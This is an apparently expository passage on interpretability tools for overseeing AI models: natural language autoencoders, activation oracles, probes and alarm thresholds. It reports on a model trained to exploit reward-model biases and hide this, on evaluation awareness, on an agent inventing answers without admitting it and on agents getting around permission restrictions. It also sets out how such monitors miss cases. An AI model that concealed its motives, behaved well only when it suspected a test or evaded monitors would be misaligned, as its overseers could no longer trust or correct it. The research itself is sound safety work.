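Researchers make an NLA from two copies of the model they want to study, the target model. The first copy becomes the *activation verbalizer*. The researchers prompt it to describe an activation, and they include a placeholder token in the prompt. A language model normally converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it, but the researchers replace the placeholder's numbers with the activation. The verbalizer then writes an explanation, usually four or five short passages.

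The second copy becomes the *activation reconstructor*, which receives only the explanation. The researchers cut this copy off at the layer from which the activation came. They take its activation at the end of the text and apply a learned adjustment to get a guess at the original. If *h* is the original activation, *z* the explanation and AR(z) the guess, training minimises the squared error, averaged over many activations and explanations:

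L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The researchers scale all activations to length 1 beforehand, so only their direction counts. They report the result as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. To take invented numbers, if guessing the average produces an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. This doesn't mean that 70% of the explanation is true, because the formula compares only activations.

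Training has two stages. The first is a warm start, which is needed because an untrained copy of the target model produces nonsense when given an activation in place of a word. The researchers cut off text snippets at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to write Claude's summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This typically yields an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Claude never sees the activations, so at this stage the verbalizer is learning to imitate Claude's guesses.

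The second stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes explanations, the reconstructor turns each one back into an activation, and the verbalizer earns a larger reward when the reconstruction error is smaller. The reconstructor also continues to train on these explanations. With this training, NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

Explaining one activation can take about 500 tokens (350 to 400 words), which is long for live use because it takes more than a minute to read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reduces the computation by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and explaining the average. This worked well for signs that a model was making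 something up, which lasted for the whole invented passage, but badly for a secret word that a model was withholding, which showed up mostly at the token that opened the reply.

### What the loss leaves open

The loss measures the distance between two activations and has no term for whether the explanation is true or readable to a person. The two models could in principle learn a private code, or the verbalizer could copy out the original text for the reconstructor to process again.

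Some early runs without a warm start degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this with the warm start and a penalty on drifting from the writing style it teaches. They looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning. The verbalizer sometimes quotes the source text, but it can't reproduce a whole context longer than its explanation.

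Ordinary training can nevertheless produce private codes, at least in toy models. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained small NLAs on stories and marketplace scenes made from templates, so that every fact was known. In all five standard runs, training produced some false wording that the reconstructor depended on. A separately trained reconstructor could make little use of this wording, although it still responded to the true statements. Nobody has found such codes in the released NLAs.

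The loss can also fail to reward true information. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. Let μ be the average of all the activations that fit an explanation. The smallest expected error that any reconstructor can then achieve is

2 − 2‖μ‖

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A correct explanation that narrows this down to east or west rules out half the possibilities. But east and west average to zero, as do all four directions, so the smallest average error is 2 with or without the explanation, and the verbalizer gets no extra reward for the information.

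Lek and colleagues propose Flow-NLA, a variant in which the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. An explanation that rules out north now earns a reward, because it helps the reconstructor correct a noisy copy that points north-east. On three open models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in useful information, and unsupported claims grew more slowly than with the standard loss.

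### Cases in which the explanations led somewhere

The most practical result so far concerns an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA explanations referred to Russian even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. When they replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In five transcripts, each with a reply in a different language, the explanations mentioned that language early and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

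The model seemed to be giving too much weight to the user's supposed native language. The researchers suspected that the cause was faulty training examples, with the prompt translated into English but the answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is good evidence for the NLA's explanations because the training data exist independently of the NLA. Retraining the model without these examples would test more directly whether they caused the fault.

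In other cases, the researchers used the NLA itself to intervene. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it completes with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the explanation already referred to a rabbit. The researchers then tested whether the model was relying on this:

1. They edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
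2. They ran the original and the edited explanation through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other. The difference, Δ, is a direction that leads from rabbit to mouse.
3. They added this direction to the model's activation at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. At sufficient strength, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the commonest endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. It did work consistently on Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

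Since the edit introduced the word "mouse", the steering might just have made the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation and steered with the difference. This edit contained no number for the model to copy. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and steering with a random direction had a smaller effect. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to reproduce on Anthropic's public interface.

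These two experiments show that an explanation can pick out something that affects the output. But they are selected cases, and the researchers could see the model's answer before deciding which words to edit.

### The audit of a misaligned model

A fairer test gives an NLA to an investigator who doesn't know what to look for. Anthropic researchers had earlier trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive. They had it read documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of *reward models*, the models that score answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because the invented study claimed that reward models give such recipes higher scores.

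The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the model and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. It succeeded if its report established that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases, rather than just listing odd habits.

According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help in any condition. The SAEs revealed features for particular biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. In a typical successful run, the auditor got the model to show one of its habits, ran the NLA on the reply, and found explanations that mentioned known reward-model biases.

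The improvement is large in relative terms, but an auditor with an NLA still failed at least 85% of the time. The result also depended on choices that would be hard to make in a real audit. The text from an NLA trained at a later layer did not mention reward models, and the researchers chose the earlier layer because previous work had found the relevant feature there. They also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, which an earlier version had undervalued. The new rules applied to every condition but probably helped the NLA most.

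When auditors could search only the early training documents, the search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. They often queried "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost at once. The NLA is therefore most useful to people who can't search a model's training data, which includes most operators.

An operator usually has the transcript too, and a strong language model can read it. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether explanations reveal anything the text doesn't. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to guess a writer's age group or native language, or the period in which a book was written. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, Qwen did better when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the original text. So its activations held information it could not report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better still. Someone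 supervising a small model might therefore learn more by giving the transcript to a larger one, at least for facts about the text.

### How often the explanations are wrong

NLA explanations regularly contain *confabulations*, which are specific, plausible statements that are false. In an example from Lek and colleagues, the source text says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly described the sentence as being about somebody's real name, but the names it gave were wrong: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

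As in this example, the explanations typically got the theme right and the details wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from explanations by the Opus 4.6 NLA and compare them with the source text. Claims about the theme matched the text more often than claims about named people, named works or quotations. Even the false claims were usually related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a real chronicle of the Joseon dynasty that the passage did not mention under that title.

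The researchers also found that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the NLA's explanations for several of a text's last ten tokens. They therefore look for recurring themes and give little weight to a detail that appears once. This method helps investigators more than operators, who would have to compare ten long explanations to use it.

Lek and colleagues measured how common the problem is in four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. One judge model answered questions about the source using only the explanation, and another checked each claim in the explanation against the source.

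| Target model | Questions about the text answered correctly | Correct continuation picked from ten | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

So an explanation can be highly informative even when most of its claims are unsupported. A reader will usually get the subject right from the whole explanation, but any one sentence they pick out will usually be unsupported. An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, though. A correct statement about what the model expected to come next might count as unsupported because the source text couldn't confirm it.

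Researchers disagree about whether more training makes this worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as the FVE rose. The two groups studied different models and used different judges, so both findings may be correct. Neither group found that better reconstruction made the text more truthful. Bazzani and Mossing also found that late in training, explanations became less useful for some purposes, such as identifying the method behind a mathematical answer, even while reconstruction was still improving.

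### The reconstructor as a lie detector

The reconstructor is only a weak check on whether any single claim is true. A claim that doesn't match the activation should make the reconstruction worse, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. But these differences were too noisy to judge individual claims reliably.

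Dingeto replaced claims with false alternatives instead of deleting them. He changed 1,517 specific claims from a released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, one at a time, and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. It got detectably worse for only 1.6% to 4.2% of the claims, depending on the threshold. This is a lower bound because the test was not very sensitive. A similar test, applied to a topic that the activation was known to contain, detected it only 28% of the time. Reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when he masked the content words, which suggests that it depends on the gist.

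*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports a similar gap between the gist and the details. It used the reconstructor to judge which of two explanations better fitted an activation. The reconstructor picked the right one in all 320 comparisons when the alternative was the explanation of an activation from another conversation. When the alternative was the same explanation with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", it picked the original only 60.2% of the time. That result could be due to chance, since the test covered 35 conversations and the standard error was 6.7 points.

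Denamganaï let the reconstructor compare each explanation with the real activation, an advantage no human reader has. But he assumed that the unedited explanation was true. Many claims in these explanations are already false, and choosing between two false claims would pull the result towards 50%. The figure for claims that start out correct may therefore be higher.

Bazzani and Mossing trained directly for accuracy by adding a short final phase in which Claude Opus 4.8 rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, with little loss on most of their other tests. In an earlier attempt, they had used the same reward throughout training, and the verbalizer avoided errors by becoming vague. For a notice about a Korean-language event at Cornell, the standard NLA invented details about Berkeley and Loyola, while the version rewarded throughout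 training described an "academic event" involving Korean language or culture, in what was likely a university setting.

All these checks concern claims about the text the model was reading. Anyone can check "the passage mentions a king" against the passage, but there is no equivalent source for checking "the model regards this permission as an obstacle", the kind of claim an operator would most want to rely on. The error rate for such claims is unknown. They could be more reliable than claims about details of the text, if they behave like claims about themes, or less reliable, because the verbalizer learned to describe a model's thinking from summaries that were themselves guesses.

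Researchers can get indirect evidence in a few cases, for instance by varying something that ought to make a model suspect it is being tested. Bazzani and Mossing constructed another such case. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the runs in which it invented an answer without admitting it. Some explanations of its activations indicated this with phrases such as "mock license records". Only about 1% of explanations from honest runs falsely indicated invention. The low false-alarm rate is encouraging, but the share of inventions detected varied widely between training runs of the NLA. The researchers also knew only that the model had invented its answers, and had to infer that it was aware of doing so.

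### Asking a question with activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is also a language model that reads activations, but it answers a question about them, such as "What language is this text in?" It works from the activations alone, whereas Circuit Oracle follows the edges of an attribution graph. To train an activation oracle, researchers need activations for which they already know the answers to some questions. For example, they can take a conversation in which the user tells the assistant to include a paradox about quantum mechanics, and train the oracle to answer questions about how the assistant will respond.

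An oracle suits an operator better than an NLA in one respect, because the operator could ask it directly whether the agent is trying to get around a restriction and get a short answer. An NLA writes about whatever helps rebuild the activation, which may be grammar or punctuation.

The wording of a question can influence an oracle's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their Opus 4.6 verbalizer into an oracle and found that simple wording changes moved its test scores by about 10 percentage points. "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" were meant to test the same thing but gave different results. The oracles also confidently made up answers. In a test where the model had been asked about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle said that users choose the code "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable, which had nothing to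 do with the model's reasons.

Such inventions are harder to spot than an NLA's because they fit the question. An unprompted mention of Russian in an NLA's output is some evidence, but an oracle's "yes" when asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian may only reflect the question's wording. The oracles were trained on a single narrow set of questions, and better training might reduce both problems. Starting from an NLA's verbalizer improved the oracles compared with starting from an untrained copy of the model. A method that needs less compute, in which the model first learns to reproduce the text before an activation, often worked about as well.

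### Identifying a state without explaining it

Suppose an explanation contained no invented details. It could still fail to explain why the model acted as it did. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue for this as follows:

1. An explanation of an internal state is faithful if the role it gives the state is the role that the state really plays in producing the output.
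2. The score of an NLA explanation depends only on how well the reconstructor can recover the activation from it.
3. To recover an activation, the reconstructor needs text that singles it out. Text can do this without describing what the activation does.
4. A statement about the activation's role therefore earns credit for moving the reconstruction closer to the original, and it earns the same credit whether it is true or false.
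5. So a high score is no evidence that the statement about the role is true.

They illustrate this with a state that is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", which an explanation describes as the model deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to identify the state. If so, deleting the part about softening bad news, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would barely change the explanation's score. Researchers could distinguish these versions by altering the state, because each version implies a different effect on the model's behavior.

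Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already advise treating explanations as hypotheses and confirming them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that this works for language switching or rhymes, where other means exist. But there may be no independent record of the truth about a hidden objective or strategic deception in a real model, and these are the cases where people most want the tool.

The steering experiments are the best answer to the argument. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" altered the reconstruction enough to change the model's choices, so the words about reward did more than identify the topic. Late-layer activations also differ partly according to what the model is about to do. In the couplet, "rabbit" both helped identify the activation and correctly predicted the next line. The same words can therefore identify a state and describe its role, so premise 3 may matter less in practice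 than in theory.

Šekrst and Geld accept that such words can affect the reconstruction, but point out that the evidence about the state's role came from the model's behaviour after steering, not from the reconstruction score. This seems right. The experiments show that some explanations are correct about a state's role, but no one could have identified which ones from the score. Even the reward experiment leaves open whether the state was a belief about the reward or just a representation of the instructions, since both would respond to the steering the same way.

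A larger experiment suggests that the gap matters for ordinary behaviour too. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from models' responses to realistic prompts and measured which changes to the prompt removed them. For example, the researchers asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script in which randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, typically as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the misleading names had evidently caused most of the errors.

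They then showed an AI agent the transcript and a proposed change, and asked whether the change would affect the behaviour. Some agents could also consult an NLA, an activation oracle or an SAE. None of the three tools improved on reading the transcript alone, and this held for both target models and for agents from three companies. The NLA's output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but when the change did affect the behaviour, the output stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

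Karvonen and colleagues note that most of these behaviours were simple mistakes or odd choices, and that a model may represent something like deceiving a grader more distinctly. They still think the tools can be valuable, because no other method gives the same evidence about a model's internal states. But they want causal claims based on the tools to count only as "suggestive evidence". They also observe that most published case studies don't compare the NLA with a careful reading of the transcript, so it is usually unclear how much the NLA added.

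Šekrst and Geld suggest presenting the two kinds of statement separately. For the disk-space agent, one field might read "related to a permission setting", and another "unverified: the agent is trying to get around it". To test the second statement, an investigator could edit it and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score is no evidence for the statement. If it does change, the investigator can steer the agent with the difference between the two reconstructions, in a safe copy of its environment, and see whether it stops trying to get around the setting. This takes far less work than building an attribution graph, but a negative result would be hard to interpret, because steering failed about half the time even for the couplet, where the explanation was probably right.

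## Alerts and scores in place of explanations

An operator supervising the disk-space agent might not need to know how the agent represents a permission setting, as long as an alarm goes off when the agent is about to bypass one. On this view, operators need a warning with a known error rate, and explanations of the mechanism are for researchers.

An alarm has advantages over an explanation in words. It takes almost no reading, and people can check its predictions afterwards against what the agent did. After enough cases, they can tell how often it is wrong, even if nobody understands why it works. Its designers also choose a property that bears on a specific decision, so an alarm is less likely than a feature label to be accurate but irrelevant.

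### Training a probe and setting its threshold

The usual detector is a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They start from prompts labelled as attacks (ℓ = 1) or harmless (ℓ = 0), run the model on each, and record its activations at one middle layer. The simplest probe averages the activations of all the tokens in a prompt into one list of numbers, x̄, and computes

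p = σ(w · x̄ + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the offset *b* to make the following loss small on average:

−[ℓ log p + (1 − ℓ) log(1 − p)]

This penalises confident mistakes most. The weights *w* define a direction in activation space, much as a row of an SAE's encoder does, but here the labelled examples determine it. The score *p* is an accurate probability only if attacks are as common in live use as in the training data, and they are usually far rarer.

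Somebody then has to choose a threshold τ above which the system acts. Kramár and colleagues choose the one that minimises a weighted average of error rates on separate data. They weight false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are rare and the system should almost never block an ordinary user. They also weight those false alarms 25 times as heavily as false alarms on harmless security questions, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

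The simple probe fails badly when an attack sits inside a very long prompt, because averaging over all the tokens dilutes the attack's signal. The researchers' preferred probe takes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average. The table compares both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to judge the text itself.

| Detector | False alarms: ordinary requests | False alarms: security questions | Missed: short attacks | Missed: attacks in long prompts | Missed: attacks disguised as stories |
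|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe | 1.05% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Preferred probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

Some other designs, which used the highest-scoring single tokens, missed almost no attacks in long prompts but gave false alarms on 8% to 82% of long harmless ones. The preferred probe performs nearly as well overall as the language model with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation, because the activations already exist. Kramár and colleagues combined the two in a cascade where the probe decides clear cases and passes uncertain ones to the language model. Passing on about 8% of requests gave a lower estimated error than either detector alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

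This is good evidence that an activation-based alarm can work in a real product. But these probes classify what a user is asking for, which experts can label by reading the prompt. To train a probe that detects when an agent is trying to get around a restriction, researchers need examples of agents doing so, which are harder to collect and label.

### SAE features as detectors

An SAE feature can do the same job. If researchers already have a feature that responds to bypassing restrictions, they can raise an alert whenever its activity passes a threshold. One feature is often too narrow, so they may combine several. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for tasks such as classifying the sentiment of a text. The method ranks features by mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether a feature is active helps in guessing the label. It then fits the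 same kind of classifier as the simple probe to the activity of the top 1, 20 or 100 features. For comparison, the paper also uses probes on the full activation and on 20 random active features.

Such a detector is attractive because it has named parts, so an alert could list the features that contributed most. However, an SAE computes its features from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks, and the reconstruction error shows that they lose some. With unlimited labelled examples, the best classifier on the full activation would do at least as well as the best one on the features. A classifier on the features can do better only if they make the property easier to learn from limited examples or leave out misleading detail. It would also inherit the faults of SAEs, such as the gaps that absorption leaves in general features.

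Researchers disagreed in 2025 about whether SAE features outperform ordinary probes in practice. According to a survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, one group reported good results for SAE classifiers against probes that read only the last token's activation. When another group let the probes read all the tokens and learn how to weight them, the SAE's apparent advantage shrank. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the choice of baseline may not fully explain the disagreement, since the two studies also differed in other ways.

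Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in the same year that plain linear probes detected harmful intent in prompts better than SAE-based ones. In December 2025, Smith, Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress directly. Astral Codex Ten's lay guide, *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, likewise says that attempts to use features for practical work such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods.

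In 2026, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommended starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known, and giving probes and SAEs the same number of labelled examples when comparing them. They saw a stronger case for an SAE when researchers want to discover what to look for, or to use one dictionary to investigate many questions. An operator's alarm has a known target, so their advice favours a probe, although an SAE may have helped someone find that target.

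*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tests linear probes and SAEs on combinations of concepts that never occurred together in training, and argues that both fail to generalise to them. A linear boundary that separates the combinations seen in training may not separate new ones. A probe trained on agents evading file permissions might therefore miss an agent that evades a spending limit.

### From a good ranking to a usable alarm

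Researchers often summarise a probe's quality by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC averages over all thresholds, but an operator's alarm uses only one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, fixed thresholds in advance that should have kept false alarms to 5% or 10% of harmless cases, then counted how many target cases each monitor caught.

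| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Caught, 5% setting | Caught, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| The model will refuse | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| The agent will obey a planted instruction | 0.922 | 0% | 11% |

The activations did help in the first two tasks. For high-stakes requests, a monitor caught 38% at the 5% setting using only the words, and 64% when it could also use activations. In the third task, the agent read data in which an attacker had planted instructions. At the 10% setting, other monitors for that task caught more than half of the unsafe cases but gave false alarms on 19% to 20% of the safe ones, about twice the intended rate. This was a demanding test, with only 38 unsafe cases and ten attempts per case, any of which could set off an alarm. It still shows that a threshold chosen on one set of tasks may not keep false alarms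 at the intended rate on another.

Counting false alarms per check instead of per task can also mislead. If each check on a harmless task has a false-alarm rate *p* and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* checks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If checks are independent, a 5% false-alarm rate per check becomes a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over 10 checks and 64% over 20. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reports this problem for agents that sometimes leaked information. With a threshold that gave false alarms on about 5% of calls to the model, a probe caught most leaking calls during development, but it also raised at least one alarm in a sizeable share of the episodes in which the agent refused to leak. With a threshold that gave false alarms in about 5% of harmless episodes, the probe caught only about a third of the leaking episodes before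 the first leak.

Low false-alarm rates are also expensive to establish. Gao shows that certifying a rate of at most α, with a chance δ of being wrong, takes at least

log δ / log(1 − α)

independent harmless tasks. For a 5% rate with 95% confidence, this is 59 tasks. By the same formula, a rate of 1% takes 299 tasks, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. In one of Gao's four settings, only 23 were available, so the monitor had no valid threshold and raised no alarms at all.

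### Turning explanations into a score

Text explanations can also be used to compute a score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their NLA to measure *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only because it suspects a test falsely reassures its developers, and it may never mention the suspicion. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda names earlier Anthropic work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence on the Google DeepMind team's change of direction.

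The procedure takes 50 random tokens from Claude Opus 4.6's replies in a transcript and produces an NLA explanation for each. A grader then decides whether any of the explanations refers to being tested, and one such explanation is enough to flag the transcript. The grader has to distinguish an explanation like "this is a safety evaluation context" from one that only describes the format of an exam question. It agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations they had graded by hand.

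The method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary transcripts (4%) from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the transcripts contained no statement by the model that it suspected a test.

The researchers can't observe what the model believes, so they tested whether the score changes when the belief should change. They compared evaluations with ordinary use. They also steered the model towards or away from representing a test, and the score rose or fell accordingly. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the score fell or stayed the same on all of them, although some of the differences were within the noise.

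These results show that the score is higher when a model is more likely to suspect a test. They don't establish the score's scale, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it a relative measure. A score of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time. The rule that one explanation in 50 is enough to flag a transcript is also arbitrary. If the 4% came from independent errors, the grader would be wrongly flagging about 0.08% of explanations, and sampling 100 tokens instead of 50 would nearly double the share of flagged transcripts even if the model didn't change. The 4% is itself uncertain, since 2 cases in 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%.

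The score can also miss awareness that the model states in its reply. In an evaluation that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected suspicion of a test less often than the model stated it. The statement takes up a small part of a reply thousands of tokens long, so a random sample of 50 tokens usually misses it, and even the explanations for neighbouring tokens didn't mention a test.

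A relative measure is enough for a developer comparing two versions of a test, but an operator deciding about one transcript needs to know how often a flag is right, which this score doesn't measure. The score is also slow for live use, because 50 explanations can total 25,000 tokens per transcript.

### When harmful actions are rare

Even an accurate alarm gives mostly false alerts if harmful actions are rare enough. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and that an alarm catches 95% of harmful actions and goes off on 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million actions, 100 are harmful and the alarm catches 95 of them. It also goes off on 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless actions. The share of alerts that are real is

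95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

The alarm is still informative, because a flagged action is 94 times as likely to be harmful as an average one. But an operator who spends two minutes on each alert needs about 336 hours to find 95 harmful actions. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 for half of the alerts to be correct, and to about 1 in 25,000 for 7 in 10 to be correct, as in the earlier example.

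The threshold can change these shares drastically. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) gives a small real example from software that detects computer intrusions. Over 179 stretches of recorded activity, the same scores gave 4 true alerts and 1 false one at one threshold, and 4 true and 38 false at another. Both thresholds caught every attack, but the share of alerts that were true fell from 80% to under 10%.

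A second check can remove most of the false alerts. Suppose it forwards 90% of true alerts and 5% of false ones, and its mistakes are independent of the first check's. About 85.5 of the 95 true alerts and 500 of the 9,999 false ones remain, so the share of true alerts rises to about 15%. The operator now needs less than 20 hours to review them, but 14 or 15 harmful actions are missed instead of 5.

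If the second check is an explanation, such as an NLA's description of the activation that set off the probe, it may well be wrong when the probe is wrong. For example, if the agent has just read a manual about bypassing restrictions, the activation probably represents that topic. The probe then gives a false alarm, and the NLA's explanation is likely to mention bypassing restrictions because that helps to rebuild the activation. If such a check let through 60% of the false alerts instead of 5%, only 1.4% of the remaining alerts would be real, but all of them would come with an explanation that seemed to confirm them.

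Information theory sets a limit here. Gao points out that a model computes its activation *A* from the text *O* that it has read. If *Y* stands for whether the action is harmful, then

I(Y; A | O) = 0

An ideal reader who knew all of the text would learn nothing more about *Y* from the activation, and someone who could make perfect use of the activation would learn nothing more from an explanation based on it alone. Real probes are far from perfect, and a linear one uses a single direction, so an NLA may pick up something that the probe missed. The size of this gain has to be measured by running the NLA on the probe's own false alarms.

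Checks that use different inputs can still fail on the same cases. In the tests by Kramár and colleagues, the preferred probe used activations and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the text, yet both gave many more false alarms on harmless security questions than on ordinary requests. For the disk-space agent, searching for another copy of the backups would be a more independent check.

### What a bare alert leaves out

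Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved towards monitoring. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team had mainly aimed to fully understand how neural networks work, but over the past year had turned towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what they are doing, which would make monitors that read activations more important. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

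The update only partly supports the case for alarms, because it gives investigations equal weight. Anthropic's models have exploited real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and the team helps find out why. Lindsey notes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its situation drove the decision. An alarm can prompt such an investigation but can't explain why the model acted as it did.

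If 15% of alerts are real, operators have to separate them from the false ones, and a score such as "Alert: 0.93" doesn't help them do that. They can't tell whether the agent is evading a permission restriction or reading about how people evade them. They also can't choose sensibly between refusing the action and asking for a different approach, because an agent that is trying to get around a restriction may respond by finding another way around it. If they refuse the action, they can't tell the agent's user what was wrong.

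Listing the features behind an alert would only appear to fill this gap, because a feature can predict a behaviour without causing it. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) switched off single features and measured the change in the model's answer. Among features that had any effect, predictions based on how a feature's activation varied with the answer got the direction of the change right 17% to 35% of the time. Predictions from gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer is to a small change in the activation, were right 91% to 97% of the time. In an example they chose afterwards, a model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature ranked first as a predictor barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. An engineer who tried to stop an agent's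 behaviour by suppressing the features named in an alert could easily have no effect or make the behaviour worse.

An easier addition would be to show which text triggered the alarm. The preferred probe in the Gemini study takes its score from the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens, so a display could highlight that stretch. If the highlighted text is in a manual the agent opened, the operator has some reason to suspect a false alarm. If it is in a command that changes a permission, the operator knows what to check before approving.

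## When a shorter account is still accurate

An alert that highlights ten tokens and adds a sentence about them still leaves out nearly everything the model computed. It is tempting to conclude that any message short enough for an operator must be false. The argument runs as follows:

1. Each step from the activations to the message discards information about the model.
2. Later steps can't recover what earlier steps discarded.
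3. A message that lacks some of this information misdescribes the model.
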